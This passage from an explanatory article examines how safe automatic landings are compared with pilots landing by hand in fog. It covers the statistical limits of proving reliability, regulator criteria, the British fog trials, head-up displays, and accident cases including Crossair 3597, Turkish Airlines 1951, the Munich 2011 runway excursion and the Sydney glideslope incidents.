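(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*)

The 95% upper bound is the accident rate at which an accident-free record of that length would occur only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*pn*) to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

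| Landings without an accident | 95% upper bound on the accident rate |
|---|---|
| 100, a typical test programme | 3 in 100 |
| 50,000, the Trident's total by 1980 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

Requiring 99% confidence raises the last figure to 46 million landings. At 95% confidence, a single accident raises it to about 47 million. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each making 1,000 landings a year, 1% of them automatic, would need 3,000 years to make 30 million automatic landings.

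The calculation also assumes that the landings are all alike. A record built up mostly in clear weather with light winds is weaker evidence of safety in fog, and a new version of the flare software may behave differently from the one used in those landings.

Computers made this problem harder. Engineers can measure how fast a mechanical part wears out on a test bench, but software fails in situations that its designers handled wrongly, and every copy fails the same way in the same situation. Two papers published in 1993 examined whether anyone could show that software meets the aviation targets.

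Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of such software. Ordinary testing would take far too long. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour would require about three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. They also found that reliability growth models, which project how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, still require excessive testing.

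Another possible way around the problem is to have separate teams write different versions of the program, hoping they will not make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. If one failure in 1,000 affects both versions, both will fail together once in 100 million hours, which is a hundred times as often. Telling these cases apart by testing would take hundreds of millions of hours, so testing for independence is about as hard as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli argued that independence was the key assumption behind this kind of design, and that experiments could not establish it at the levels of reliability aviation needs.

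In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) distinguished building a system that is good enough from demonstrating that it is, a distinction that a numerical target tends to obscure. They thought the demonstration was more often the obstacle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements of 10^-9 per hour had prompted the 1993 paper.

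An automatic landing system may well have fewer than one accident in ten million landings, but this is hard to know, which matters when comparing the system with pilots. Suppose an engineer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then sees the system complete *n* landings without a failure. The chance that it will complete another *n* without a failure is only one half. Anyone more confident than that must have reasons besides the landing record.

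### What regulators rely on instead

Regulators draw those reasons from the system's design, development and behaviour in service. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018), which covers the airlines' side of approval, lists typical fail-operational arrangements, including those of the VC10 and the Trident. No single failure should remove the Category III capability altogether, and no combination of failures may prevent a safe go-around unless that combination is extremely improbable.

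Redundancy does not protect against a design error that all the channels share. Authorities deal with that risk mainly by setting strict requirements for how programmers specify, review and test the code. One software standard, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development work, because the available methods could not be trusted. A careful process is a good reason to expect fewer errors, but nobody can derive a probability of 10^-7 from it.

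Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that engineers should design life-critical systems with validation in mind, so that few components interact and their failures combine in simple ways. Autoland suits this approach fairly well because it does one narrow job for a few minutes with few inputs.

According to the FAA, the manufacturer first shows that the system performs well enough, the approval process confirms this, and the airline then monitors its performance for as long as the system is in service. EASA accepts that flight tests may need support from in-service data or analysis. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, considered it still impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software went into operation, which makes the early years of service partly a continuation of the test.

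Monitoring can't confirm a rate of one in ten million any faster than the 3/*n* rule allows, but it can check the more frequent events on which the safety calculation depends, such as disconnects and long touchdowns. If the calculation allows one disconnect in 1,000 approaches and an airline sees ten, engineers will know within a few thousand landings that something is wrong. I think regulators can therefore claim only that monitoring can catch a bad estimate early, not that it can prove an estimate correct.

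### Giving the pilot no reason to take over

A sound autopilot offers little protection if the pilot disconnects it at 50 feet, so EASA regulates how the landing looks to the crew. Unless something has failed or conditions are extreme, the autopilot's control movements and flight path must not be unusual in ways liable to make a pilot intervene. The FAA expects the autopilot to straighten the aircraft in a crosswind much as a pilot would, typically with one wing low. After touchdown, the aircraft should turn towards the centre line early enough for the crew to see that the system is working.

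These clauses could exclude an autopilot that flew more accurately but in an unfamiliar way. That is probably justified, because a pilot in fog has only a few seconds to decide whether a strange movement is a fault, and taking over by mistake means disconnecting a working autopilot and flying by hand while surprised.

The FAA goes further and requires a fail-operational system, once below its alert height, to suppress any alert that a failure has reduced it to fail-passive. A warning at that point might lead the crew to go around or take over unnecessarily. After such a failure, the crew supervise the system for a few seconds without knowing that it has lost its backup. Suppressing the alert is safer only if a second failure is as unlikely as the engineers calculated.

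In a hybrid system, a failed head-up display can also show false guidance that conflicts with the autopilot, and the pilot may have no view of the runway to tell which is right. EASA requires that such a failure must not lead the pilot to disconnect a satisfactory autopilot and follow the faulty display. The backup must also agree with the autopilot closely enough to "retain pilot confidence", a phrase listed among the additions in EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2 — Change Information*.

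All of this protects the pilot's trust in an autopilot that is working, but smooth, familiar flying is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is in the right place. EASA requires an alert when the aircraft strays too far from its approach path, while the FAA accepts such alerts without requiring them. The alert is based on the aircraft's distance from the radio beam, so it gives no warning when the aircraft follows a bent beam.

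## Pilots who land by hand in fog

A pilot who takes over an approach in fog must judge the aircraft's position and direction from a few lights, which is harder than moving the controls. In *Pilot Factors Considerations in See-To-Land*, Swartz, Condra and Madero (1976) asked how little a pilot can see and still land reliably by eye. They drew on about 270 approaches that US Air Force pilots flew in a small jet between 1964 and 1972, some with a runway visual range of only 45 metres.

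### A few lights and a few seconds

At a height of 100 feet on a three-degree path, the point the aircraft is heading for is about 580 metres ahead. When the RVR is 370 metres, the pilot cannot see that point. The aircraft's nose also hides the nearest ground, which leaves a visible strip of perhaps 180 to 240 metres. At 140 knots, the aircraft covers that distance in about three seconds.

The pilot may also see less than the reported RVR. The instruments measure visibility horizontally beside the runway, while the pilot looks down at a slant through fog of varying thickness. In British measurements at two airports, visibility along this slant was roughly 65% to 85% of the RVR. Fog also drifts in patches, and visibility along a runway can double in ten seconds.

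Pilots need to see fewer lights to steer than to judge height. In the Air Force trials, pilots were willing to take over the steering four to six seconds before the descent, and an aircraft on a normal approach loses about 60 feet in five seconds. Calvert, a British researcher cited by Swartz and colleagues, argued that pilots can judge their descent reliably only once they see the point they are heading for. If they can see 400 metres, that point comes into view when their eyes are about 70 feet above the ground. The Air Force pilots needed three or four seconds to make sense of a strip about 180 metres long. In that time, an aircraft at 70 feet would descend to about 30 feet.

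Fog also creates illusions. Shallow fog, which forms on clear, calm nights, is seldom more than 200 feet deep, so a pilot above it can often see the lights through it. Most of the lights disappear as the aircraft sinks into the fog, and the shrinking view makes the pilot feel as if the nose has pitched up. Pushing the nose down makes the view look normal again but steepens the descent. In deep fog, the view usually grows on the way down, but the pilot still can't see the point ahead and feels too high.

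Habit makes this worse. Pilots landing by eye in clear weather tend to fly a path of about four degrees, which is steeper than the radio beam, and cross the threshold at around 15 feet, much lower than an aircraft following the beam. Below about 150 feet, a pilot on the right path is therefore higher than usual and may be tempted to dive for the runway, which pilots call ducking under. Both the illusions and the habit can lead pilots to descend too steeply and hit the ground short of the runway.

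The limits on what pilots may attempt did not come from measurements of these abilities. When the American pilots' union asked why the decision height for Category II was 100 feet, the FAA replied that nobody had studied where it should be, although work on obstacle clearance supported it. The FAA had halved the Category I decision height because the required RVR was also half that of Category I. But Category I approaches usually end below a cloud base, where the pilot suddenly sees the runway, while Category II approaches usually end in fog.

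### The monitored approach

Looking back and forth between the instruments and the fog takes up much of the time available. Royal Air Force researchers found that looking from outside to the instruments and back took an average of 2.39 seconds. In a fog chamber in California, members of the pilots' union found that a pilot already looking out could pick up the green threshold lights, but one who looked up from the instruments tended to fix on the nearest bright approach lights and took almost three seconds to identify the threshold.

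In the procedure most American crews used in the 1970s, the captain flew on instruments while the co-pilot looked for the lights. When the co-pilot reported seeing enough to land, the captain looked up and had to make sense immediately of a view the co-pilot had been watching develop for several seconds.

The monitored approach, BEA's answer to its early fog accidents, reverses these roles. Air France's night mail pilots developed a version in which the co-pilot flies the approach, by hand or with the autopilot, while the captain supervises and then starts looking outside. If the captain sees enough to land, he or she says "I have control" and lands. The co-pilot keeps watching the instruments, ready to go around. If the captain has said nothing by the decision height, the co-pilot goes around without asking.

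This makes the go-around the default, so if the captain is still unsure at the decision height, the aircraft climbs away without the captain having to act. It also keeps one pilot on the instruments throughout. But captains tended to take control too early, when they could see enough to steer but not enough to judge the descent. The airlines that used the method also relied on crews who trained and flew together. Swartz and colleagues concluded that crew procedures, as pilots then practised them, did little to make these landings safer.

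They also thought the rules were too vague about what a pilot had to see. Larry DeCelles of the pilots' union wanted crews to see at least the runway threshold before going below the decision height. Joseph Ferrarese, an FAA official, told him that the condition itself was no problem, but that the geometry of some instrument landing systems could leave the threshold hidden in uniform fog. Ferrarese had argued in 1966 against regulating how much of the ground a pilot must see, because too many factors affected it. The current American rule, which the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) reproduces, is a compromise. For ordinary approaches, the pilot must have one of ten listed features, such as the threshold or the runway lights, distinctly in view. If that feature is the approach lights, the aircraft may go no lower than 100 feet unless the pilot can also see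 certain red lights near the runway. The FAA sets separate requirements for Categories II and III.

### The British fog flights

Brown and Gurney explained that airlines hoped to land in Category III fog with simpler, fail-passive autopilots, which would be acceptable only if a pilot could finish the landing after the autopilot disconnected. The British government's research establishment at Bedford tested this from 1975 to 1980 with two airliners, a BAC 1-11 jet and an HS 748 turboprop, looking for the point at which pilots could no longer land by eye. According to *The development of Automatic Landing*, pilots completed many of the HS 748's fog landings by hand from a decision height of 50 feet.

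On clear days, a screen called a "fog blind" covered part of the windscreen and opened gradually to imitate what a pilot would see in fog. In real fog, the crews flew one autopilot approach after another. A pilot who took part recalls in *BLEU in the 1970s* that one pilot looked out and decided whether to land while the other watched the instruments. They swapped roles after three approaches so that the pilot looking out did not grow too familiar with the lights. The scientists on board sometimes offset that pilot's localizer reading, so that the aircraft came out of the fog to one side and the pilot had to judge whether there was room to correct.

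The programme's main report is known publicly through a summary that safetypee (2009) posted on a pilots' forum, in *CATIII operations. Go around below DH*. The pilots landed successfully by hand at a runway visual range of 240 metres and sometimes much less.

| Pilot's task | Where success began to fall, or was still complete | Lowest RVR for a landing |
|---|---|---|
| Take over at the decision height | Fell below 220 m | 150 m |
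| Take over after a simulated autopilot failure below it | Still 100% at 200 m | 120 m |

Pilots coped with thicker fog when the autopilot failed later, probably because by then it had brought the aircraft closer to the runway, where the lights were easier to read, and the pilot had already decided to land. The failures in the first row were not necessarily dangerous. They included approaches on which the pilot did not decide in time, and completed landings that involved too much work.

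These limits are well below the RVR of about 370 metres that Swartz and colleagues considered roughly the lowest for landing by eye. The British result depended on an accurate autopilot bringing the aircraft down to 50 feet, which left the pilot little to correct. Aircraft design also matters, and EASA's criteria favour aircraft that approach slowly, manoeuvre easily and do not seat the pilot far above the wheels.

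The trials support using a pilot as the backup for a fail-passive autopilot, but they can't show how reliable that backup is. To meet the one-in-ten-million target, a pilot can mishandle only about one takeover in 10,000. Showing that directly would take about 30,000 takeovers without an accident. Each would have to surprise the pilot, but the Bedford pilots knew they were being tested.

### Landing with a head-up display

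A pilot can't rely on the ordinary instruments to land when the lights are too faint. In tests for the FAA in the 1960s, the usual instrument panel became less useful for flying by hand below 200 feet and "completely unacceptable" at 100 feet. DeCelles argued that a display too poor to fly by was also too poor for checking an autopilot. An Irish airline captain, St. John McCloskey, objected more strongly, saying that a record of a million safe automatic landings was no good to him because he wanted to know what the system was doing on the approach he was flying.

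A head-up display gives the pilot better guidance. Its computer works out corrections from the radio beams and the radio altimeter, much as an autopilot does, but shows them as a symbol instead of moving the controls. The pilot steers to keep a second symbol, which marks where the aircraft is heading, on the first. According to Horizon Air's *FAA Certifies "Fog Buster" System on Q400 and CRJ-700 Aircraft* (2002), the display also improves safety because pilots less often have to look down at the gauges and then refocus outside.

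Early tests of head-up displays gave poor results. In the fog chamber, pilots using a head-up display made their decision 36 feet later, on average, than those who looked up from the instruments. The Air Force then flew about 35 approaches with a simple display mounted on the aircraft's nose, in an RVR as low as 120 metres. The pilots switched their attention between the display and the runway, although the display's supporters had hoped they would take in both together. They concentrated more on the display as they got lower, and missed many of the runway lights. Swartz and colleagues concluded that head-up displays could not yet justify lower limits.

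Alaska Airlines nevertheless made the idea work. It installed its first display in late 1987 and eventually equipped 23 Boeing 727s. Kaiser (1994), in *Improved Operational Reliability and Safety with HUD*, reported more than five years of successful use, with pilots flying and landing by hand to Category IIIa limits. The Air Force's display had shown steering commands but not the aircraft's attitude. With guidance good enough to follow all the way down, a pilot no longer has to combine different kinds of information from the lights and the screen, which the Air Force pilots had struggled to do.

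According to *Alaska Airlines recognized for firsts*, a trade magazine credited the airline as the first to use a head-up display in Category III weather, in 1989. Aviation Week's *HUDS GO BACK MORE YEARS* objected that Swissair had by then used one for seven years on its MD-81s, down to a decision height of 50 feet. Both may be right in a sense, because most earlier users had watched an automatic landing through the display, while Alaska's pilots flew the landing themselves.

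Cost helped the idea spread. FlightGlobal reported in the 1990s that Horizon was equipping 23 small turboprops for around $12 million, or about $520,000 each. UPS chose the display for its 727s after considering an autopilot upgrade that would have reached only Category II. The display's manufacturer, which had a commercial interest in the choice, called that upgrade "expensive and difficult". FlightGlobal reported that the display would let UPS crews land by hand at an RVR of 210 metres instead of 550.

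The American visibility limit is now 600 feet, or about 180 metres, according to an airline pilot commenting on Air Facts Journal's *The Strangest Instrument Approach I Have Ever Flown*. The pilot says 737 crews at American Airlines disconnected the autopilot at 1,000 feet on such approaches and flew the rest by hand, with the throttle still automatic. They had to see the runway before touchdown, which is not required for fail-operational autoland, even in visibility as low as 300 feet, or about 90 metres. Some airlines fitted only one display, and a pilot whose seat had none could not land in these conditions, a former 737 pilot notes in Air Facts Journal's *Hand flying a Category IIIA approach and landing with almost no visibility* (2023).

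A head-up landing is therefore only partly a contest between human and machine, because the computer calculates each correction and the pilot makes it. A bent radio beam would mislead both. The pilot has the advantage of seeing the lights before touchdown and, sometimes, of knowing the runway. An article in Air Facts Journal describes a Boeing 767 that made a hard automatic landing in San Francisco fog because a dip in the runway disrupted its radio altimeters. The captain knew about the dip and, when landing by hand, always tried to touch down before it.

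### Eighty approaches in a simulator

EASA starts from the same touchdown limits for head-up landings as for autoland, but it allows a different way of meeting them. If wind has proved to affect performance most, the manufacturer can have pilots fly 80 approaches in a simulator, in the strongest winds for which it seeks approval, blowing from eight directions. EASA considers this an adequate test if no more than 20% of the approaches end in a go-around.

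That would be a poor result for an autopilot, whose landing system is allowed to cause go-arounds below 500 feet on only 5% of approaches. But the 5% limit covers ordinary conditions, while the pilots face the worst permitted wind every time. A generous allowance also makes sense for safety, because penalising every go-around would encourage pilots to continue bad approaches.

The number of approaches is harder to defend. If 16 of the 80 end in a go-around, 64 landings remain. A pilot who landed badly one time in 100 would still have about an even chance of making all 64 landings well, yet the limit for landing short is one in a million. Engineers can run an autopilot's software through millions of simulated landings, but they can't do that with a pilot. Eighty approaches in strong winds can reveal guidance that is hard to follow, but they are too few to establish that pilots and autopilots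 land equally accurately, so the equality is partly an assumption.

### Crossair 3597

A simulator test also can't show whether a tired crew will go around when the rules require it. On the night of 24 November 2001, an Avro RJ100 of the Swiss airline Crossair struck a wooded hill on its approach to Zurich, killing 24 of the 33 people on board. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final Report No. 1793* reconstructs the descent from the flight recorders.

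The crew had prepared for an instrument landing on runway 14, with a radio beam to guide the descent. Air traffic control at Zurich then switched arrivals to runway 28, where the approach gave direction and distance but had no such beam, so the crew had to manage the descent themselves. They had to stop descending at 2,390 feet above sea level unless they could see the runway or its approach lights. Another Crossair crew had just landed there and reported that the weather was close to the minimum and that they had not seen the runway until they were about 2.2 nautical miles away.

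| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 41 | The captain says they have ground contact, and the co-pilot agrees |
| 26 | The aircraft reaches the minimum altitude, and the captain says they are continuing for the moment |
| 14 | An automatic voice calls 500 feet above the ground |
| 4 | The voice calls "minimums" at 300 feet, and the captain quietly wonders about going around |
| 2 | The captain orders a go-around, and the autopilot disconnects |
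| 0 | The aircraft hits the treetops |

The captain could see some ground, but not the runway or its lights. This showed that the aircraft was out of cloud, at least in places, but not that it was on a safe path. The other crew's report may have made it easier for him to continue, because it gave him a reason to expect the runway soon. Twelve seconds after passing the minimum, he repeated that the other crew had seen the runway at two miles. The wreckage came to rest 4,050 metres, or about 2.2 nautical miles, short of the runway. If the other crew had measured from the runway, the aircraft hit the hill at about the distance where the captain expected to see the runway.

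Investigators found that the captain had deliberately gone below the minimum without the required view, and that the co-pilot had not tried to stop him. Fatigue had impaired the captain's judgement. He had worked more than 15 hours the day before, partly as a flying instructor, and on the day of the crash he had started work more than 13 hours earlier with another training flight. He also had a history of breaking procedures, according to FlightGlobal's *Crossair pilots are faulted for sinking below minimum descent altitude*. The investigators criticised the airline for failing to act on his weaknesses. They also noted that the crew's chart did not show the hills and that the airport had no system to warn of aircraft flying too low on that approach.

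On this flight, the captain was both controlling the aircraft and looking for the runway, and the co-pilot's silence allowed the descent to continue. In a monitored approach, the co-pilot would have climbed away at 2,390 feet if the captain said nothing. That might have saved the aircraft, but a captain willing to continue on a glimpse of the ground could still have taken over by saying "I have control".

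The accident is weak evidence against flying by hand, because the autopilot was on until two seconds before impact. It kept the aircraft descending at about 1,200 feet per minute while the captain decided not to stop. A better autopilot would not have changed that decision. A glideslope would have given the crew a safe path down, and an automatic warning might have alerted them sooner.

### No count of hand and machine in the same fog

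No public dataset appears to compare manual and automatic landings in the same fog. Boeing, the International Air Transport Association (IATA) and ICAO publish accident rates for airline flights, but their headline figures do not separate manual landings from automatic ones. Because pilots make nearly all landings by hand, the overall rate of landing accidents is close to the rate for manual landings, but it mostly reflects landings in good visibility. Even in a dataset that separated the two, a flight such as Crossair 3597 would be hard to classify, because the autopilot was flying and the captain had chosen to continue.

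Studies of approach accidents have a similar limitation. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Killers in Aviation* (1998) identified the main causes of death in aviation as accidents during approach and landing, and controlled flight into terrain, which means flying a working aircraft into the ground, as the Crossair crew did. This shows where the danger was concentrated, but not whether pilots or autopilots handle fog better. A lack of accidents can be just as hard to interpret. In 1976, more than six years after airlines were approved to land in Category II weather, Swartz and colleagues knew of no accident caused by the hazards of doing so, but they questioned how often crews had used the approval.

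There is no direct data, so the British trials are the best guide to where landing by eye fails. Below an RVR of about 200 metres, even pilots who received the aircraft in a good position at 50 feet began to have too little time or too few visible lights. Autoland does not depend on a view of the runway, so it is very probably the safer choice there when the equipment is working and the radio beams are protected. In thinner fog, where a pilot with a head-up display can also land, neither the trials nor the accident record shows which is safer.

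Airlines could narrow this gap by comparing touchdown points in head-up and automatic landings. They can estimate each point from flight recorder data, and some airports receive both kinds of landing on the same foggy mornings. With 400 landings of each kind, analysts could estimate the spread of touchdown points to within about 7%. By contrast, comparing fatal accident rates near one in ten million would take tens of millions of fog landings.

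## Automatic approaches misled by bad signals: Amsterdam 2009, Munich 2011 and Sydney 2025

Nobody publishes a worldwide count of automatic landings, so their share of all landings is an estimate. The European Commission's *Few aeroplanes land automatically but new systems could make this the norm*, a magazine article written before 2022, puts the share at about 1% of commercial flights "by some estimates", without naming any. Clandestino (2015), an anonymous contributor to a pilots' forum, reported a similar share, with six automatic landings in about 570 flights in a year. All six were for practice, three to qualify on new equipment and three to stay current.

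Airlines have better figures, but apparently nobody combines them. An engineer who worked on autoland at FedEx explains in *How often do airliners use autoland?*, a forum thread begun by russ_watters, that airlines record every attempt and every success and usually report them monthly to their FAA inspector. FedEx had each aircraft make a practice automatic landing every 30 days, because a fault in backup equipment that crews seldom use can otherwise stay hidden until a foggy day. Flight recorders could also supply a count. Barry (2018), in *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, examined about 14,000 flights made in a year by a fleet of Airbus A319s. On nearly 80% of them, the crew flew by hand for only about four minutes, including the take-off, but Barry does not say how many of the landings were automatic.

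If airlines make around 35 million flights a year and 1% of them land automatically, that would be 350,000 automatic landings a year. At that pace, it would take about 85 years without an accident to show that the accident rate is below one in ten million automatic landings.

Success rates are equally weak evidence. Norden reports that one airline had a 99.3% success rate over 725 automatic landings, but with only five failures, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 450 to 1 in 60. A landing can also count as unsuccessful because of a minor fault. In Norden's example, an aircraft lost one level of redundancy at 500 feet. The 99.3% is therefore the share of landings in which everything worked, and the share of safe landings was higher.

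No published investigation appears to describe a fatal accident during a certified automatic landing in Category III weather with the beams protected, but nobody keeps a list that would settle it. Airbus' *A Statistical analysis of commercial aviation accidents 2026* (2026) covers accidents back to 1958, but it sorts the rates by accident type and aircraft generation and does not separate automatic landings from manual ones. In an anecdotal account of one aircraft type, a contributor to the forum thread *Arming both ap for approach* recalls no significant low-visibility events caused by the Boeing 727's autopilot, and says the trouble came when crews disconnected it and tried to land by hand with very little in view.

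If most automatic landings are for practice, then autopilots mostly land on unprotected beams. The best-documented failures also happened outside Category III weather.

### Amsterdam: a height of minus eight feet

Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed short of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009. One autopilot was flying the Boeing 737-800 down the runway's radio beams and an autothrottle was controlling the engines, but the flight was not attempting an automatic landing. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport* (2010), nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots.

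The aircraft had two radio altimeters. The autothrottle used the left one, and would switch to the right one only if the left system detected an error in its own reading. The left altimeter began giving wrong heights soon after take-off from Istanbul. On the approach it read −8 feet with no sign of a fault, and investigators never found out why.

Just before touchdown, the autothrottle closes the throttles for the flare. It does this when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended far enough, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the autopilot is not holding or capturing a selected altitude. At 2,000 feet, with a false radio height of −8 feet, only the last condition was unmet. When the crew selected a fixed rate of descent, that condition was met too, and the autothrottle closed the throttles about five nautical miles from the runway. The autopilot was using the right-hand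 altimeter, which was correct, and it kept raising the nose to stay on the glideslope as the aircraft slowed.

| Seconds before impact | Height | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 2,000 feet | The throttles close and the word RETARD appears on both pilots' displays |
| 86 | Between 2,000 and 1,300 feet | The third pilot mentions a radio altimeter failure, and the captain agrees |
| 76 | 1,300 feet | The aircraft reaches the glideslope |
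| 39 | 750 feet | The speed drops below the 144 knots the crew had selected |
| 15 | 460 feet | The control columns shake to warn of a stall, at 107 knots |
| 6 | About 350 feet | The crew push the throttles fully forward, but the aircraft has already stalled |

The recovery took nine seconds to begin properly because the autothrottle reversed the first attempt to add thrust. The first officer pushed the throttles just over halfway forward as soon as the control columns shook. The captain then took control, the first officer presumably let go, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the throttles back to idle.

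The pilots had several signs of a problem. Their displays showed RETARD for nearly a minute and a half, and the captain's also showed −8 feet. A landing gear warning had sounded several times earlier in the descent. As the speed fell, the frame around the airspeed flashed and the nose rose to 11 or 12 degrees above the horizon.

For most of that time, however, closed throttles looked normal because the aircraft had to slow down and descend at the same time. Air traffic control had turned it towards the runway so close in that it met the glideslope from above. The crew were also busy. The first officer was new to the route, the captain was instructing, and they were still working through the landing checklist below 1,000 feet, although the airline's rules required a go-around by then. Their manuals did not explain that a faulty left altimeter could affect the autothrottle.

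Boeing knew this could happen, because in 2004 its safety board had discussed two flights on which it did, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that it was not a safety problem, partly because pilots received enough warning to intervene. That year Boeing also added a warning to a guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure, telling them not to use the associated autothrottle for an approach if a radio altimeter was out of order. Boeing gave crews no procedure for an altimeter that failed in flight.

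The statistics were also incomplete. Flight recorders at several airlines showed several times as many false altimeter readings as pilots reported. Turkish Airlines had two similar incidents shortly before the crash, but the crews did not report them because the fault did not recur on the return flight and could not be reproduced on the ground.

The Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing to make the altimeters more reliable, and asked regulators to have the autothrottle's response to false heights corrected. It also asked them to consider an audible low-speed warning and to require regular practice in recovering from a stall, which the captain might not have had for years.

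Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* reports on a New York Times investigation that blamed Boeing's "risky design choices and faulty safety assessments". "Buried" is a little unfair to the published report, which criticises Boeing's handling of the problem in 2004 and addresses its first recommendation to the company. But the Board had withheld Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation into accident of TK1951* (2009), a study of the crew's actions. It released the study in response to the newspaper, according to a post in *Turkish Airlines B737 crashes in Schiphol Amsterdam*.

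### Munich: a go-around button that had just stopped working

Singapore Airlines flight 327 reached Munich from Manchester around noon on 3 November 2011. The morning fog had lifted, leaving a visibility of two kilometres and a cloud base of 300 feet, and the captain of the Boeing 777 chose to land automatically. The airline's manual recommended this whenever the cloud base was 500 feet or lower or the visibility was two kilometres or less. German controllers had to protect the beams only when the cloud base fell to 200 feet or the runway visual range to 600 metres. In weather between those limits, the airline recommended automatic landings on beams that controllers did not have to protect.

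The crew did not tell air traffic control what they planned. The tower controller had a queue of departures left over from the fog and let a smaller jet, a BAE 146, take off ahead of the landing 777. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what followed.

Fourteen seconds before touchdown, when the 777 was at about 110 feet, the departing jet began to disturb the localizer signal. At about 30 feet the signal started to indicate that the 777 was drifting right of the centre line, so the autopilot banked left. Comparing the 777's three receivers revealed no discrepancy, because all three picked up the same distorted signal. The disturbance was also too brief for the airport's monitors to register.

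The left main wheels touched down first. At about that moment the captain called for a go-around and said later that he also pressed the go-around button. Clicks on the cockpit voice recorder support his account but don't prove it. On the 777, the button stops working once the calculated height of the wheels is below two feet and either main landing gear is on the ground, so it had no effect. The captain could still have pushed the throttles forward by hand, but the crew thought a manual go-around from the runway would be more dangerous than staying on it.

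Two seconds after touchdown, the captain began pressing the right rudder pedal. This had no effect while the autopilot was engaged. Seven seconds after touchdown, the aircraft ran off the left side of the runway at 123 knots. Three seconds later, the pilots' combined force on the pedals disengaged the autopilot. The aircraft swung about 40 degrees to the right, crossed the runway and stopped in the grass on the other side. Nobody was hurt, and the aircraft was undamaged.

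The 777 was already off the runway when the BAE 146 passed the localizer antenna. The fog precautions would have required the BAE 146 to pass it about half a minute earlier. The airport had also moved the antenna from 350 to 1,000 metres beyond the end of the runway to reduce reflections from the Airbus A380, so departing aircraft took longer to clear it.

The Munich pilots could see the runway, with two kilometres of visibility, and had instructions in their manuals to guard the controls because the beam might bend. Norden had given similar advice four months earlier, saying that pilots should take over as soon as the landing starts to go wrong and should not try to help the autopilot with the rudder. In the New York incident that Norden describes, the crew disconnected the autopilot three seconds after touchdown, while the Munich autopilot stayed on for ten.

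A crew landing a Boeing 787 at Sydney in August 2015 did better. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Flight below lowest safe altitude involving Boeing 747, N416MC* (2017), a departing aircraft disturbed the localizer beam when the 787 was at about 100 feet. The pilots knew that the beam was unprotected and had prepared to intervene. They immediately disconnected the autopilot and landed by hand. The Munich pilots had also prepared for trouble, but they planned an automatic go-around and did not notice the problem until about 30 feet.

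The BFU thought it should become standard worldwide for crews to tell controllers when they plan an automatic landing. The German air traffic service said its controller would have held the BAE 146 back if the crew had told him or her. The airline added simulator training for localizer errors below 50 feet and for go-arounds begun after touchdown.

### Sydney: a minute of waiting

On 10 September 2025, a Tasman Cargo Boeing 767 freighter from Hong Kong was approaching Sydney in cloud, with all three autopilots engaged. The crew had told the controllers that they planned a practice automatic landing, but this made no difference. According to the ATSB's *Descent below glideslope involving Boeing 767, VH-XQU, near Sydney Airport* (2026), an A380 taxied onto the runway in front of the glideslope antenna as the 767 was about to join the glideslope. A second A380 then took its place at the holding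 point.

| Seconds after the nose dropped | Altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 4,000 feet | The nose moves from four degrees up to about two degrees down |
| 15 | 3,730 feet | An autopilot caution appears, with a line through the glideslope mode |
| 45 | 2,900 feet | The recorded glideslope error is at the end of its scale |
| 73 | 2,200 feet | A low-altitude warning appears on the controller's radar screen |
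| 82 | 1,850 feet | The first officer disconnects the autopilots |
| 90 | 1,700 feet | The aircraft levels off, about 1,000 feet below the glideslope |
| 108 | 1,550 feet | The crew begin a go-around |

The disturbed beam dipped about 300 feet below its proper path, so the autopilot captured it too early and lowered the nose. It then detected that the signal was unstable, stopped following it and held the aircraft's attitude using its motion sensors. Holding the attitude normally prevents sudden movements during a brief disturbance, but here it kept the aircraft descending at about 1,650 feet per minute. When the signal recovered, the aircraft was probably too far from the glideslope for the autopilot to capture it again.

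This mode gives pilots no direct indication that it is active for the first 15 seconds, but after that the crew had a clear caution. The first officer, who was flying, saw that the aircraft was descending too fast and no longer following the glideslope. A relief pilot sitting behind read out the correct altitudes from the chart and reported calling for a slower descent. But the crew thought they were high enough to have time, and discussed changing to an approach that used only the localizer. The airline allowed this change if they could complete the preparations early enough, but a 2021 Boeing bulletin called for a go-around.

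All three pilots believed that controllers were keeping other aircraft out of the critical area near the antenna. The captain assumed this because of the weather, and the other two because they had announced an automatic landing. But Sydney protected the area only when the cloud ceiling was 600 feet or lower or the visibility was 2,000 metres or less, whether or not a crew had announced an automatic landing. The tower controller should have told them that the beam was unprotected, but the pilots had not yet switched to the tower's frequency.

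Even full protection would not have helped, because it starts only when an arriving aircraft is within about four nautical miles of the runway, and the beam began to deviate when the 767 was about 15 miles out. After the 2017 incident, the Australian air traffic service had warned that aircraft more than four miles out would always be exposed to significant interference while other aircraft taxied onto that runway from either of the two holding points.

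In that very similar incident in February 2017, a Boeing 747 freighter began to descend towards the same runway on a false glideslope while a 787 waited near the antenna. The captain compared the two pilots' displays, saw failure flags on both and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. That was a good response, but the aircraft still descended to 1,559 feet, nearly as low as the 767 did in 2025. Two more 747s had similar descents the following month.

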